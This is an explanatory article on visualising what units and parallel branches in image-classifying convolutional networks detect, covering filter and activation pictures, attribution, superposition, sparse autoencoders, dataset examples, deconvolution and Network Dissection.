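# Visualising what units and parallel branches of vision networks detect

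## Units, weights and branches in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly for images. Each of its layers applies a set of small numerical filters at every position of its input and passes the results to the next layer. Training on labelled photographs adjusts the filters until the network's final outputs match the labels, so a trained image classifier contains thousands of filters whose purpose no one specified. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, try to find out what each filter responds to. Much of their evidence consists of pictures of the numbers in the filter, photographs that produce its largest outputs, or synthetic images optimised to produce large outputs. Some networks also divide their filters among parallel branches, and the same pictures can then show whether filters of one kind are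 concentrated in one branch.

### Convolution by hand

A 3×3 filter is a grid of nine numbers, called its weights. Applying it to a 3×3 patch of a grey image means multiplying each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adding up the nine products. Suppose every row of the filter is (-1, 0, 1). A patch with rows (0, 0, 1), dark with a bright right-hand column, gives 3 because each row contributes 1. A uniform patch of any brightness gives 0 because the left and right columns cancel. The reversed edge, with rows (1, 0, 0), gives -3.

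Most networks then pass the sum through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The reversed edge therefore ends up with the same output as a blank wall. This filter detects vertical edges that brighten from left to right and nothing else; for the opposite edge the network needs another filter with the signs flipped. (Networks also add a learned constant, the bias, before the ReLU. It is zero here.)

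The filter can also slide across a larger, 5×5-pixel image in which every row is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). It fits in three horizontal positions, where its outputs are 0, 3 and 3. The rows are identical, so each of the three vertical positions gives the same three outputs. The resulting 3×3 grid is the filter's activation map for this image, and each number in it is an activation.

The second 3 in each row comes from a patch with rows (0, 1, 1), which differs from the patch that gives the first 3 only in its middle column, where the filter's weights are zero. An edge at half the contrast gives 1.5, and so does a full-contrast edge that fades out halfway down. Many different patches produce the same activation, which is the basic reason nobody can tell what a filter detects from the size of its outputs alone.

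Here, a unit is one such filter together with the outputs it produces at all positions. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and a single position in it a "neuron", while others call the filter itself a neuron. The first branched layer of InceptionV1, one of the two networks described below, has 256 units, and each produces a 28×28 map of 784 activations for a single photograph, so the layer has about 200,000 neurons under the first definition and 256 under the second.

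### Weight tensors, receptive fields and directions

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each first-layer filter has three grids of weights, one for each colour. The next layer takes as input the activation maps of all the units in the first layer, and each of its filters needs a separate grid of weights for every map. All the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, or tensor. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives its shape as relative x position, relative y position, input channels and output channels, where "relative" means relative to the filter's current position.

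Fixing the output channel selects one unit and leaves a width × height × input channels block of weights. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a flat grid that can be printed as a picture. Papers often show first-layer filters because a unit's three grids combine into one small colour image. They seldom show the filters of hidden units, meaning units in any later layer, because each unit may have a hundred grids or more, and a grid cannot be interpreted without knowing what its input unit detects.

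Stacking layers also enlarges a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its output at one position. A 3×3 filter on the image has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A 3×3 filter on top of that layer covers three neighbouring positions across, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide. Layers that skip positions make receptive fields grow faster, since neighbouring outputs then lie further apart in the image.

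At each position, the outputs of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A direction is a weighted combination of the entries in that list. Suppose a layer contains the edge unit from above and its mirror image, whose weights have the opposite signs. Adding their outputs with equal weights gives a direction whose value is 3 on a vertical edge of either kind and 0 on a uniform patch, which neither unit does alone. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit.

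There are infinitely many directions and only a few hundred units, but *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives a reason to look at the units first. The ReLU activation function acts on each unit separately, which often makes a network more likely to represent properties with individual units than with arbitrary mixtures of them. Olah calls the set of unit directions a privileged basis, and adds that many units do not fit this argument.

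### AlexNet and InceptionV1

Most of the evidence on branches comes from two networks, both trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used in the field's main competition. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published the first, AlexNet, in 2012. They trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), and to save time they placed half of the filters on each and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as two branches that run separately for the first two layers and then rejoin. Later layers divide again.

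Splitting a layer across two GPUs removes part of its weight tensor. If each GPU holds half of the input channels and half of the output channels, no weights connect the inputs on one GPU to the outputs on the other, so the layer has half as many weights as an undivided one. A second-layer unit on the first GPU can use only first-layer units on the same GPU. The first-layer filters ended up mostly black and white on one GPU and mostly in colour on the other.

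Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built branches into their network on purpose. InceptionV1, the image classifier of Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, also goes by the name GoogLeNet, and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge with a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. After a few ordinary convolutions come nine Inception blocks. Each block sends its input down four branches at once:

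- a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the input channels at a single position and ignores the neighbours;
- a 3×3 convolution;
- a 5×5 convolution;
- a 3×3 max-pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, and then a 1×1 convolution.

The block then concatenates the four outputs, stacking their activation maps into one longer list of channels for the next block. Researchers name the blocks mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b, in order of depth. A suffix identifies the branch, so mixed3b_5x5 is the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

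The design started from the idea that units with correlated outputs should feed a common unit in the next layer. Szegedy and colleagues argued that, near the input, most groups of correlated units lie at a single spot of the image, where a 1×1 filter can cover them, while a smaller number spread over a wider area and need larger filters. They expected the share of 3×3 and 5×5 filters to grow with depth. The widths they published do not follow that rule closely. The 3×3 and 5×5 units together outnumber the 1×1 units by 2.5 to 1 in mixed3a, by about 3 to 1 in mixed4d and by only 1.3 to 1 in the last block. They also wrote that it was still uncertain whether the network's quality came from the principles that had led to it.

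Large filters are expensive when the input has many channels. Szegedy and colleagues therefore placed a 1×1 convolution with few outputs, a bottleneck layer, in front of the 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions. In mixed3a the input has 192 channels, and the bottlenecks narrow it to 96 and 16, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, counts as reductions by a factor of two and of twelve. A direct 5×5 convolution from 192 channels to 32 would need 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. Going through 16 channels takes 3,072 weights for the bottleneck and 12,800 for the convolution, about a tenth as many. The widths of the first two blocks are these:

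| Branch | mixed3a: bottleneck | mixed3a: output units | mixed3b: bottleneck | mixed3b: output units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | none | 64 | none | 128 |
| 3×3 | 96 | 128 | 128 | 192 |
| 5×5 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Pooling | none | 32 | none | 64 |
| Whole block | | 256 | | 480 |

The 5×5 branch holds one in eight of the units in mixed3a and one in five of those in mixed3b. If training scattered detectors of some kind at random across the units, about these fractions of them would be in the 5×5 branch. A branch can be said to specialise in a kind of detector only if its share of those detectors exceeds its share of the layer's units.

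Branches of one block also differ in how much of the image their units cover. The filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list imply that, for an image 224 pixels wide, a unit in mixed3a has a receptive field 27 pixels wide in the 1×1 branch, 43 in the 3×3 branch and 59 in the 5×5 branch. Large shapes might therefore cluster in a 5×5 branch simply because only its units have receptive fields wide enough to cover them.

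Branches are more isolated in AlexNet than in InceptionV1. Both of AlexNet's branches start from the raw image and stay separate for two full layers. In InceptionV1, every branch receives the complete output of the previous block, including what the other branches produced there, and stays separate for only one convolution, or two if it has a bottleneck. The bottleneck is mostly what isolates a 5×5 branch, since everything the 32 units of mixed3a_5x5 receive from the previous layer must pass through 16 channels. *Visualizing Weights* reports that the individual units in such narrow layers are often hard to interpret, and it usually computes the combined effect of the weights on either side of the bottleneck instead.

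### Residual blocks as branches

Later image networks mostly dropped explicit branches. The commonest design became the residual network, or ResNet, in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. With input x₀ and two blocks F₁ and F₂, the outputs are

x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)).

In a diagram, the blocks appear one after the other. But in the last line, F₁ and F₂ are terms of one sum, so Voss, Goh and colleagues suggest in *Branch Specialization* that they can also be read as parallel branches. This is only partly true, because the input of F₂ includes the output of F₁. When F₂ makes little use of that output, the two blocks act almost like parallel branches. The researchers suspect that this happens mostly in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, where the exact depth of one block may hardly matter.

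Inception blocks concatenate the outputs of their branches, so a unit's position in the list of channels shows which branch produced it. Residual blocks all add their outputs into the same channels, and the sum alone does not show what each block contributed. To study specialisation in a ResNet, one has to look at the units inside the blocks, before the addition.

### Pictures of weights, activations and attributions

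Images of a network's insides can show several different quantities, and captions do not always make clear which. Olah compares the weights to the instructions of a compiled program and the activations to the contents of its memory while it runs. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so a picture of them describes the network in general and does not depend on any input image. Activations are specific to one input. A picture of them shows where in that image a unit responded and how strongly, but not what caused the response or what later layers do with it.

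Attribution is an estimate of how much each part contributed to a given output. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, the estimate is a linear approximation:

attribution of part i = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of the part (or the brightness of a pixel) and the derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the output y rises when aᵢ rises. They sort the quantities by purpose: activations describe what the network detected, gradients what would change its behaviour, and attributions what caused its present behaviour.

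The edge filter shows how weights and attributions differ. Its weights have a column of -1 on the left and a column of 1 on the right. On the patch with rows (0, 0, 1), its activation is 3. The attribution picture for the same patch has a 1 at each of the three right-hand pixels and 0 everywhere else. The left column's attributions are 0 because its pixels are black, and a weight of -1 times a brightness of 0 is 0. Someone who saw only the attributions would conclude that the filter detects a bright bar and would miss that it also requires darkness on the left.

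The attributions are worse for the reversed edge, where the sum is negative and the ReLU is flat. The gradient is therefore 0 and every pixel receives an attribution of 0, even though the bright pixels on the left keep the unit inactive.

Olah and Satyanarayan's group acknowledge such weaknesses in attribution. When parts of the input interact non-linearly, the share assigned to each can depend on the order in which they are assumed to be added, and the group cite work that found many attribution methods unreliable. They regard attribution between adjacent layers as sound because the step from one layer to the next is close to linear, but they have less confidence in attribution from a class label back to single pixels.

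### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

All these pictures are easiest to use when each unit stands for one feature, a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal case as a classifier in which each unit responds to only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks contain many such units, and many polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

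The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. For example, suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates a different pair of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. If only one feature is present, the pair of active units identifies it. However, each unit takes part in three features, so it looks polysemantic. Two features that occur together can also be ambiguous, because units 1 and 2 plus units 3 and 4 give the same activations as units 1 and 3 plus units 2 and 4. The scheme therefore works only if features are rare enough that such collisions seldom happen.

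Superposition is a theory of why polysemantic units occur, so observing such units does not prove that superposition is present. A layer with two units can represent two features without superposition, but if one feature activates both units and the other activates only unit 1, then unit 1 is still polysemantic. An Alignment Forum post makes this distinction in its title, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

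If features lie along directions that no single unit marks, one has to search for the directions. The current tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler model that someone trains on the activations of the first. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the decomposition as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x is the activation vector at one position of one image, b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction in x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the total of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero for any input. In the four-unit example, a successful autoencoder would learn the six pairs as its six directions and would represent the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) with a single fᵢ equal to 1.

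The researcher chooses the number of directions. Gorton used twice as many directions as units for the first layer of InceptionV1, four times as many for the next two and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b, and sampled activations from ten positions in each training image. The researcher also chooses the weight of the penalty, which affects the directions learned. As Gorton raised the penalty, one direction that responded to two different curves grew weaker, while separate directions for the two curves grew stronger. A learned direction, like a unit, has no label, so Gorton used real images that activate it to varying degrees and synthesised ones to find out what it responds to.

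## Reading first-layer filters and activation maps

*Visualizing Weights* recommends drawing first-layer weights as they are, because they attach directly to the red, green and blue values of the image. A first-layer AlexNet filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, which exactly fill an 11 × 11 colour image.

### Drawing a filter

Weights can be negative and brightness cannot, so the usual method puts zero at mid-grey. If 0 is black, 1 is full brightness and m is the largest absolute weight, a weight w becomes

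brightness = 0.5 + w / (2m).

If the weights for red, green and blue at one position are m, 0 and -m, the brightness values are 1, 0.5 and 0, which make orange. Red light there raises the unit's output, blue light lowers it and green light has no effect.

Some plotting scripts instead scale each filter so that its smallest weight is black and its largest is white. This moves zero away from grey. A filter with weights between 0.1 and 0.3 can then look identical to one with weights between -0.1 and 0.1, even though the first responds to any bright patch and the second ignores uniform brightness if its weights add up to zero.

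The scale m can be the largest weight in the filter or in the whole layer. Take a layer whose strongest filter reaches 0.4 and whose weakest reaches 0.004. On the shared scale, the weak filter's brightness values all lie between 0.495 and 0.505, so it looks like a plain grey square. On its own scale, it fills the full range from black to white, which hides how weak it is, and the visible pattern may be only random values left over from before training. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) used one scale per layer for a picture meant to show that deep filters become sparse, and one per filter for their statistics on shape.

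Repeating each filter's pixels is the best way to enlarge it for the grid, because smooth interpolation can make noise look like a soft pattern. AlexNet's 96 filters fit into eight rows of twelve. The order of units in a layer is usually arbitrary, so sorting them by colour or orientation loses no information. AlexNet is an exception, because the order shows which GPU held each filter.

A drawing of a first-layer filter also shows the filter's best input. Among all patches x with the same sum of squares, the one that gives the largest weighted sum is proportional to the filter w, because w · x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖, with equality only when w and x point the same way. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so grey stands for that average here.

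### Stripes and colour blobs

Most of AlexNet's 96 filters are either Gabor filters, striped patterns that fade towards their edges, or soft blobs of colour. A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped Gaussian curve:

g(x, y) = exp(-(x² + y²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + ψ), where u = x cos θ + y sin θ.

The angle θ sets the direction across the stripes, λ sets the distance between neighbouring bright stripes, and σ sets how quickly the pattern fades. The phase ψ determines whether the centre has a bright stripe, which suits a thin line, or a boundary between bright and dark, which suits an edge. With λ = 4, an 11-pixel filter has room for almost three bright stripes. The blobs have no stripes. Many are a single colour or have contrasting colours on opposite sides.

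Neuroscientists had used the same formula for years to describe cells in the visual cortex, as Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, point out. A well-known explanation for the resemblance comes from Olshausen and Field, who published a model of sparse coding in 1996. They looked for a set of small patterns φᵢ that could rebuild patches of natural photographs while using few patterns at a time. In simplified form, they minimised

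Σ (patch - Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + c Σ S(aᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pixels, aᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the patch, and S is a penalty on non-zero strengths. This is close to what a sparse autoencoder does, with pixels in place of activations. The patterns that came out were small, oriented and striped.

Photographs are full of edges, and an edge-shaped pattern can represent an edge almost alone. Building the same edge takes many single pixels, or several waves that cover the whole patch and cancel one another everywhere except at the edge. Sparse coding shows that the statistics of photographs are enough to produce Gabor-like patterns when the objective is to rebuild patches from a few patterns at a time. AlexNet was trained to classify images, not to rebuild patches or keep its first layer sparse. It seems likely that the same statistics also produce Gabor-like patterns under a classification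 objective, but the sparse coding result doesn't prove it.

A different explanation starts from symmetry. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, a 2025 paper (*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 2025) on learned filters, cites derivations

 that single out Gaussian curves and their derivatives as the natural filters for a first layer, given general requirements such as treating all directions alike. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one bright and one dark lobe and looks much like a Gabor filter with few stripes. This argument does not depend on how common edges are in photographs.

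### How Zeiler and Fergus changed AlexNet

Filter pictures can also expose faults. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) plotted AlexNet's first-layer filters and found very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, along with some "dead" filters that showed no distinct pattern. They also visualised the second layer with a deconvolutional network, which projects activations back to pixels, and saw aliasing.

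Sampling a fine pattern too sparsely produces a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing. AlexNet applies its first filters only at every fourth pixel, a stride of 4. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, samples at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 fall at five different points of the stripe cycle, and the sample at pixel 20 is back at the start. The activation map therefore rises and falls once every 20 pixels, a pattern that the image does not contain. With a stride of s pixels, the map can represent only stripes that repeat at intervals longer than 2s pixels, which is 8 pixels for AlexNet and 4 for a stride of 2.

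Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinct filters and fewer dead ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. Halving the stride quadruples the number of positions, but each filter now has 147 weights instead of 363, so the layer needs only about 1.6 times as many multiplications.

On the ImageNet validation images, Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet got its first guess wrong 40.5% of the time, and the changed network 38.4%. Top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Some of this gain may have come from changes outside the first layer. The new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer, and full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet lacked some because it was divided between GPUs. The pictures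 are good evidence that the first layer had a fault and that the new design removed it, but Zeiler and Fergus list no run that changes only the first layer, so it is unclear how much the fault had raised the error.

Zeiler and Fergus made another repair after a picture taken during training showed that one first-layer filter had grown so strong that it dominated the grid. Whenever the root-mean-square size of a filter's weights exceeded 0.1, they scaled the filter back to 0.1. Scaling each filter separately for display would have hidden the problem.

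### Activation maps for one image

To draw the activation maps for a photograph, one prepares it as in training, runs the network and saves the first layer's outputs after the ReLU. Each unit in AlexNet's first layer gives a 55×55 grid, which one can draw as a greyscale image with zero as black. Neighbouring entries come from patches offset by 4 pixels, so enlarging the map by a factor of four roughly aligns it with the photograph.

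Showing all activation maps on the same scale reveals which units respond most. Scaling each map separately shows where each unit responds, but a map with only tiny values then looks as active as any other. Bright lines along the border are often artifacts, because many layers pad their input with zeros and units can respond to the step from the image to the zeros as if it were an edge.

A dead unit gives a black map for every image. It also tends to stay dead, because the ReLU passes no gradient back when its input is negative. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton note that a unit keeps learning if some training examples give it a positive input, and they started the biases of several later layers at 1 to provide positive inputs early in training. A single black map doesn't show that a unit is dead, because a working detector of vertical edges also gives a black map for a picture of horizontal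 stripes. Counting positive outputs over a large and varied set of images is a better test.

Gavrikov and Keuper observe that filters with weights close to zero produce maps close to zero, which carry no useful information. If the unit also has a positive bias, its map is a uniform grey that stays the same from image to image.

Saturation affects activation functions with a ceiling, such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose output stays between -1 and 1. The map of a saturated unit has large flat areas at one of these limits, even where the photograph varies. A ReLU has no ceiling, but a comparable fault occurs when the bias is so large that the unit is active everywhere. The ReLU then removes nothing, and the map looks like a filtered copy of the whole photograph.

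### What a filter's picture leaves out

A picture of a 3×3 first-layer filter shows little because it has only nine coloured squares. Stripes need at least two pixels per repeat, so the filter has no room for a pattern that repeats and then fades. Networks that begin with several 3×3 layers can still detect what AlexNet's large filters detect, but they build the detector over several layers, so no single filter picture shows all of it. InceptionV1 starts with 7×7 filters, which are easier to read.

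The picture also omits the bias. The 3×3 edge filter described earlier gives 3 for a full-contrast edge and 1.5 for one at half contrast. With a bias of -2, the outputs after the ReLU become 1 and 0. The filter looks the same, but the unit no longer responds to faint edges.

Normalisation can make a unit's output depend on other units too. After the first layer, AlexNet divides each activation a by

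(2 + 0.0001 × Σ aⱼ²)^0.75,

where the sum covers the unit itself and its neighbours in the list of channels, five units in all. An activation of 100 becomes about 44 if the other four are silent and about 23 if they are also at 100. Many later networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its own typical output. Doubling all of a filter's weights then has almost no effect, and a shared scale for the layer compares sizes that mean little unless one first multiplies the rescaling into the weights.

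A picture of a first-layer unit doesn't show how later layers use it, so a clean Gabor filter may matter a great deal to the network or hardly at all.

### Filter shapes across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper collected 1.46 billion 3×3 filters from 647 published networks, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task. They counted each grid of weights between one input channel and one output channel as a filter, so a unit with 64 input channels contributes 64 filters. They scaled each filter by its largest weight and used principal component analysis to express it as a mixture of nine basic patterns. They then compared how often each mixture occurred in different groups of networks.

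The distributions of filter shapes differed little between tasks or between kinds of image. The largest differences between classifiers were in the first and last layers, contrary to the common view that early layers are interchangeable. Retraining a small ResNet from new random weights gave almost the same distribution. However, these results describe only the shapes of the filters, and two networks can have quite different detectors built from the same 3×3 shapes.

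Many grids had no useful shape at all. On average, 12% of the grids in a layer were close to zero, and in about one layer in ten more than half were. To measure variety, Gavrikov and Keuper computed the entropy

H = -Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that basic pattern i accounts for. H is 0 if every grid is a stronger or weaker copy of one shape, and about 0.95 if all nine patterns contribute equally, as in random weights. The average was 0.69, and it fell with depth. Large networks trained on small, easy datasets had the most empty and repeated grids. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had more varied ones.

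Individual filter grids from deep layers look shapeless, except in depthwise-separable networks. These networks split each convolution into a depthwise step, which filters each channel separately, and a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the results. An ordinary convolution computes Yᵢ = Σ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ, with a separate grid K for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise-separable convolution computes Yᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ), with one grid per input channel and a single number W for each pair. Each depthwise filter is therefore a single grid that can be viewed as a flat image at any depth.

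Babaiee and colleagues gathered more than a million such filters in each of two sizes, 5×5 and 7×7, and trained an autoencoder to compress every filter to a single number. They decoded evenly spaced values of that number and labelled the resulting shapes by hand. The most common was a difference of Gaussians, a bright centre in a dark surround or the reverse. Others were crosses and the derivatives of these centre-surround shapes, which resemble edge and line detectors. They classified a filter only if it was within a fixed distance of its nearest decoded shape. This covered 97% of the filters in the "tiny" version of ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, but only 57% in another, ConvMixer. The autoencoder worked poorly on 3×3 filters.

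According to *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022), the filters in depthwise layers with a stride above 1 usually resemble a Gaussian blur. Blurring removes fine stripes before the layer skips positions, so these networks seem to learn a partial remedy for the kind of aliasing seen in AlexNet's first layer.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee's group later argued that depthwise filters stay general even in deep layers. A follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), reduced the set of filter shapes to eight. The researchers replaced each filter in a trained network with the closest of the eight, allowing only scaling and a constant shift. In the largest ConvNeXtV2, which had 49,632 filters, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. Eight random shapes gave about 0.1%, which is chance for a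 thousand classes.

The eight shapes may be less special than that comparison suggests. Ten evenly spaced shapes from the group's own autoencoder also reduced the ConvNeXtV2 networks to between 1% and 23% accuracy, so a poor selection is enough to make a trained network fail. Random shapes might do better in a network trained with them from the start. Training with the eight shapes from the start gave a stronger result. Babaiee and colleagues froze the shapes, trained the rest of the network along with a constant shift for each filter, and reached 82.7% with the tiny ConvNeXtV2, against 82.5% for ordinary training.

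If eight spatial shapes are enough, most of the difference between deep units in these networks must come from the 1×1 weights that mix channels. Even a clear depthwise filter in a late layer has to be interpreted together with the earlier unit that feeds it.

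## Finding the real images that activate a hidden unit

A hidden unit's weights are hard to interpret without knowing what its input units detect, so researchers often start by running many photographs through the network and collecting the ones that activate the unit. These photographs, or crops of them, are called dataset examples.

### Collecting and cropping dataset examples

One runs the network on each image, saves the largest value in the unit's activation map along with its position, and sorts the images by that value, largest first. Saving only one position per image keeps the examples varied. Neighbouring positions cover almost the same pixels, so a single photograph of a chain-link fence could otherwise fill the display.

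One then crops each image to the unit's receptive field at the saved position. In mixed3a of InceptionV1, moving one position across the activation map moves the receptive field by 8 pixels, and the crop for a unit in the 5×5 branch is 59 pixels wide. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the crop contains only grass, the dog can't have caused the activation. Cropping helps less in deep layers, where a receptive field can cover most of the image.

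Dataset examples answer the question of which real images activate a unit. They don't settle which property of those images matters, since nine crops of dogs' heads also have fur, dark eyes and a rounded outline in common. (A later section covers experiments on how well people can predict a unit's responses from such crops.)

### Why the top nine can mislead

Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations of each unit. With 10,000 photographs, a unit in mixed3a produces 7.84 million activations, so nine of them are about one in 870,000 and may not resemble the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs, which the strongest examples do not reliably predict.

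Weak activations can matter more than strong ones if there are enough of them. Suppose a unit reaches 10 at 100 positions and 2 at 50,000 positions. The next layer multiplies all of these by the same weights. The strong activations add up to 1,000 and the weak ones to 100,000.

Gorton divides the range between zero and the largest observed activation into ten equal intervals and picks random examples from each. If the unit detects one thing, the examples should show fainter or less typical versions of it as the activation falls. If the examples change from dogs to car bonnets halfway down, the unit is probably polysemantic. Equal intervals do not show how common each activation level is, and most positions usually fall into the lowest one. One extreme image can also widen the range so much that nearly everything of interest falls into the lowest interval. A histogram of the activations next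 to the examples shows both problems.

Gorton justifies this sampling by citing the "interpretability illusion" that Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from novels were about characters taking objects out of bags and pockets.

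Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, compared with 14% for sets of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions also gave patterns 82% of the time, so a consistent set of top examples is poor evidence that a unit means anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced part of the effect to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. The top sentences in any direction tend to come from one small neighbourhood, where sentences are similar whether or not the direction has a meaning.

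This experiment compared datasets, not levels of activation, and the researchers left images to future work. It therefore supports repeating the search on a second collection of photographs more strongly than it supports Gorton's ten intervals. Oikarinen and Weng's result supports the intervals more directly.

### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Even a cropped example may contain several objects. To find out which part of it drove the unit, Zeiler and Fergus used their deconvolutional network, which runs the classifier's operations in reverse. They started from one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and then repeated these steps down to the pixels:

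1. Unpool. On the forward run, they recorded where the largest value in each max-pooling neighbourhood was. These records are called switches. The reverse run puts the value back in the recorded place and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
2. Rectify, by replacing negative values with zero.
3. Filter, by applying the layer's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally. This places a copy of each filter, scaled by the activation, at the position where the filter acted.

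For the 3×3 edge filter from the first section, an activation of 3 projects back to a patch with rows (-3, 0, 3). This is three times the filter, and it is the same for every patch that produced a 3. Deeper in the network, the projection also depends on the photograph, mainly through the switches.

One unit in layer 5 shows why such a projection is useful. The nine patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common, but their projections all showed the grass in the background, not the objects in front. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5.

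To check the projections, they slid a grey square across three photographs and measured the total activity in one layer 5 map. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the projection marked. This is good evidence that the projections mark the right place, but it doesn't test whether the lines and textures drawn there are the ones the unit responds to.

Later work gave reasons to doubt the second point. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) notes that the switches tie the result to one photograph, so it does not directly show what the unit has learned. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that the method computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, except at the ReLU. If y is the number that entered a ReLU on the forward run and R is the signal that reaches it on the way back, the two rules are

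gradient: pass R on if y > 0, otherwise 0

deconvolutional network: pass R on if R > 0, otherwise 0.

Suppose a ReLU's input is y = -2 and the signal arriving from the layer above in the backward pass is R = 5. The ReLU was inactive, so the gradient is correctly 0, but the deconvolutional network still passes back 5. If y = 2 and R = -5, the gradient is -5, but the deconvolutional network passes back 0 and so discards evidence against the unit.

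Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested what this does in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They took a photograph of a tabby cat and projected back from several of the network's class outputs. The gradient picture changed greatly from class to class. The deconvolutional picture was much cleaner but stayed almost the same, so it can't explain any particular class output.

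Their theory explains the clean picture as a partial copy of the photograph. In a layer of filters with random weights, those that respond positively to a patch of the image each resemble it slightly by chance. Averaging them cancels their random differences and leaves the patch. Guided backpropagation, a related method that applies both of the rules above, sums only these filters. About a thousand filters of 3×3 pixels in three colours are enough for a close copy. The deconvolutional network ignores the forward ReLU, but its switches mostly point to places where a filter responded positively, which has nearly the same effect.

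A network that has learned nothing can thus produce a recognisable picture. However, Nie and colleagues varied class outputs, not hidden units, so their experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects the middle layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi had asked in 2016 whether deconvolutional architectures are useful for visualising neurons, and called their answer "partially negative". Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk left such methods out of *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* because any match between the colours in the pictures and the colours that activated the units was spurious. The projections are probably still useful for finding where to look in a crop, and covering that place with a grey square can confirm it.

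### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

A person still has to look at dataset examples and decide what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method finds the label on this fixed list that best fits the places where a unit is most active.

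For each unit, they find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across all images and positions. They enlarge every activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set with a given label, the score is the intersection over union,

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

with both counts summed over the dataset. The unit takes the label with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

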